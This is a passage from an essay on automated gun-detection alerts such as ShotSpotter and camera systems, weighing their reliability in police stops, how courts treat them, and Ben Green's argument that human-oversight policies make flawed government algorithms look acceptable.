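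That argument resembles the decision rule that greater harm justifies acting on a less precise alert. It is partly reasonable, since people could die while police wait to be certain about a gunman. But the gravity of a shooting doesn't make the alert more accurate, and an innocent person is in more danger when the officers stopping them expect a gun. A court that weighs the gravity of a shooting should also weigh that danger, along with any quick check the police could have made.

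The Innocence Project (2025), which works to free wrongly convicted people, told a court in *Commonwealth v. Foster* that ShotSpotter alerts are unreliable without corroboration because they too rarely lead to evidence of gun crime. It wants courts to demand proper empirical validation first. Chicago police recorded such evidence for about one alert in eleven, though real shots probably caused a larger share of the alerts.

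*Bang!*, a law review article, criticises courts for deferring to police when a stop was brief and the officer's hunch proved correct. Judges are also likely to see an unrepresentative set of alerts. Defendants usually challenge a stop because police found something, while people who are searched and released seldom have a criminal case in which to challenge the search. Even if nine in ten stops find nothing, most rulings may concern the stops that found something.

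A camera alert could give police stronger grounds than a gunshot alert, because it points to a particular person and includes a picture. But the picture could also count against them if a glance would have shown that the supposed weapon was a bag. A jury might then have to decide, as in Denise Green's case, whether officers who skipped an easy check had acted lawfully.

### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

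Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks laws rely far too much on human reviewers. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without correcting them, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm the systems cause.

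The record of camera alerts supports the second claim better than the first. After the Kenwood incident, Omnilert and the superintendent both defended the system by pointing to human verification. A company that can always blame the last person to handle an alert has less reason to improve its detector or its messages. The first claim is too broad, because operators in Paris dismissed nearly all the alerts they received and Baltimore's safety staff rejected the Kenwood alert within two minutes. Reviewers seem to do much worse when pictures are ambiguous or when they have to hurry.

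*Unblinking Eyes*, a paper on the ethics of automated surveillance, compares manual, fully automated and partly automated CCTV on prejudice, workload and errors, and argues for the partly automated kind, which keeps a human operator. A defender of human oversight could add that imperfect reviewers still prevent harm. If a reviewer stops 95 of 100 false gun alerts, removing the reviewer for missing the other five would send police to all 100.

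This reply leaves most of Green's proposal intact, because the proposal does not require removing the reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. This would slow adoption, and a small school district could hardly run its own experiments, so a state or a testing laboratory might have to run them for many districts. For a gun detector, the state or laboratory would test reviewers on doubtful images from that detector, at the pace of a normal working day, and publish how many false alerts the reviewers passed on and how many real guns they dismissed.
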